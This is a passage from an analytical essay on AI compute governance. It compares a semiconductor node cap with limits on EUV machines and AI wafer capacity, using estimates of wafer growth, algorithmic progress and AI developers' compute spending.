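The number of machines grows by about 25% a year, and the number of wafers by a little over 30%, because newer machines are faster. True wafer growth is probably between the two, since some of the 2025 machines are already fast. Memory makers will take many of the new machines, and fabs also need buildings, etching tools and electricity, so the wafer counts show what EUV would allow, not what fabs will make.

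Over the three years to the end of 2028, the machines alone could roughly double the supply of advanced wafers. A node step over a similar period multiplies the work each wafer can do by 1.36. The growth in machines adds more than twice as much computing capacity per year as the node step, even if the parts of ASML's 2028 plan still under study all slip a little.

AI developers can also take a larger share of the wafers. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Part of this growth comes from outbidding other users of advanced chips. Anthropic's third-quarter spending equals about $40 billion a year, which would pass $2.5 trillion in three years if it kept growing fourfold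 annually. That rate can't last long, but a node cap would not slow it in the meantime.

### What better algorithms add

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted a simple relation:

ability = k × ln(training computing) + b

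The constant k measures how much ability improves with extra computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in their ability come mainly from computing. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

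The estimate is very uncertain, and the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the Llama family. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that developers cut the computing needed to match an existing ability by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. That figure depends heavily on which models are included, because a few developers reached high scores by using far more computing than necessary.

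On the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, a node step equals only about five weeks of progress. It multiplies training compute by 1.36, which raises ability by 0.168 × ln(1.36), or 0.05 units, while leading models have been improving by 0.55 units a year. If training compute were held constant, models would still improve by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the present pace.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated recent growth in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of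 training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because the company improved reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

A training run of 10^26 operations needs little silicon. If B200s achieve 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, about 7,100 of them could finish it in 90 days. Their logic dies would fit on roughly 240 wafers, before allowing for defects, and one EUV machine could do all the EUV exposures for those wafers in less than two days. At the $2.07 an hour that SemiAnalysis lists for renting a B200, the run would cost about $32 million, or 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Nearly all the rest of that spending must go to other uses, such as experiments and serving customers.

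backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A reply points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more. The worry stands even so. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 in about two and a half years.

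### Whether scarce computing would slow algorithms too

The two factors in the second formula are not independent, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. This is the best reason to think hardware limits still matter as algorithms improve. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that much of the recent gain came from algorithms and that computing is still an important foundation for research.

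*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how growth in computing affects AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, counted in human working time. In the model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, and the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing. A slowdown in chips would then slow AI by the same proportion. But the model excludes by assumption the case that worries many people most, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more hardware.

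Some algorithms also help mainly large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If computing stopped growing, developers would gain less from new techniques of this kind. The sixfold estimate comes from years when computing grew quickly, so it probably overstates what algorithms would achieve under a tight limit.

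A node cap is a loose limit, however. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45. By this formula, losing one node step leaves a lab with 1/1.36 of the computing it would have had and slows its software progress by about 13%. If an agreement instead held research computing at its present level for three years, when the lab would otherwise have tripled it every year, the lab would have 1/27 of the computing and its progress would slow by about 77%. This comparison supports Tadepalli's conclusion that governments should restrict research computing much better than it supports freezing the node.

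### Why EUV control suits a capacity cap better

Controlling EUV machines directly limits the number of advanced wafers but only loosely limits the node. If ASML stopped delivering the machines at the end of 2026, fabs could make about 40% fewer advanced wafers at the end of 2028 than under ASML's current delivery plans, but TSMC could still start A14 production that year on machines it already owned. A node cap at N2 would stop A14 but let the number of advanced wafers keep growing. Even without the cap, A14 would have reached few products by the end of 2028.

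| Source of growth | Recent rate | Stopped by a node cap? | Stopped by a cap on AI wafers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced wafers | 25–30% a year | No | Yes, for AI |
| Larger share of wafers for AI | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Denser, faster transistors | About 11% a year per wafer | Yes, eventually | No |
| Better chip design | 14% per wafer from H100 to B200 | No | No |
| Better algorithms | About 6× a year | Slightly slowed | Slowed more |

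Refusing to sell EUV machines is still a crude way to cap capacity, because AI developers can usually outbid the makers of phones and memory for the remaining wafers. If AI chips used a fifth of all EUV wafers, their buyers could get five times as many without ASML delivering a single new machine. ASML's upgrades to existing machines would add more. Governments would therefore need to limit the number of AI wafers made inside the fabs, with EUV control as a backup to keep anyone from building the capacity to exceed that limit quickly.

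Even a strict ceiling takes years to work, because it limits new chips and leaves the old ones running. Suppose AI chips last five years, and fabs doubled their output every year before the ceiling and held it flat afterward. When the ceiling began, the chips in use would equal about 1.9 years of production at the current rate. Four years later, they would equal five years of production at the same rate, so the world's stock of AI chips would have grown by a factor of 2.6. To hold the stock constant, governments would have to cut production well below that rate.

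For the next decade, the seventh premise is mostly false. With the node fixed, computing power would grow slightly more slowly, but it would keep growing as fabs produced more wafers, a larger share of them went to AI, and designs improved.

### The case for a node cap over decades

The node cap looks much better over a longer period, because gains from successive nodes multiply. TSMC introduced N7 in 2018 and N2P in 2026. By its figures, the three steps between them cut the power needed for the same work to 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.64, or 30% of its earlier level. Each watt therefore does 3.4 times as much, a gain of about 16% a year. At that rate, a cap would forgo:

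| Length of the cap | Work per watt forgone |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.6× |
| 20 years | 21× |
| 30 years | about 100× |

The other sources of growth are also more likely to run out over such a period. AI developers' share of wafers can't exceed 100%, and chip designers can't use numbers with less than one bit. Design improvements will probably get harder to find while the process stays the same. More wafers require more fabs and power stations, which are expensive and easy to see. If electricity becomes the main limit on data centres, total computing power will depend largely on the work done per watt, which at a fixed node can rise only through design or by using more silicon.

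A node cap would also be hard to undo quickly. Under a capacity cap, fabs would keep making denser chips in limited numbers, and a government that withdrew from the agreement could expand production of the latest design. A government that withdrew from a node cap after 30 years would have to catch up on 30 years of process development. AI-assisted engineering could shorten that, but a fab would still have to build each process and get it to work.

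The hundredfold figure assumes that chipmakers would otherwise keep up their recent pace. TSMC is targeting gains for A16 and A14 that are no larger than those of its last few nodes, and transistors may approach physical limits well before 30 years have passed. A cap would then prevent less progress, because progress would have slowed anyway. Even if the recent pace continued, the cap would forgo only a 4.6-fold gain after ten years, which is less than one year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. The large reductions come only in the second and third decades, after China could have reached N2's level with its own machines.
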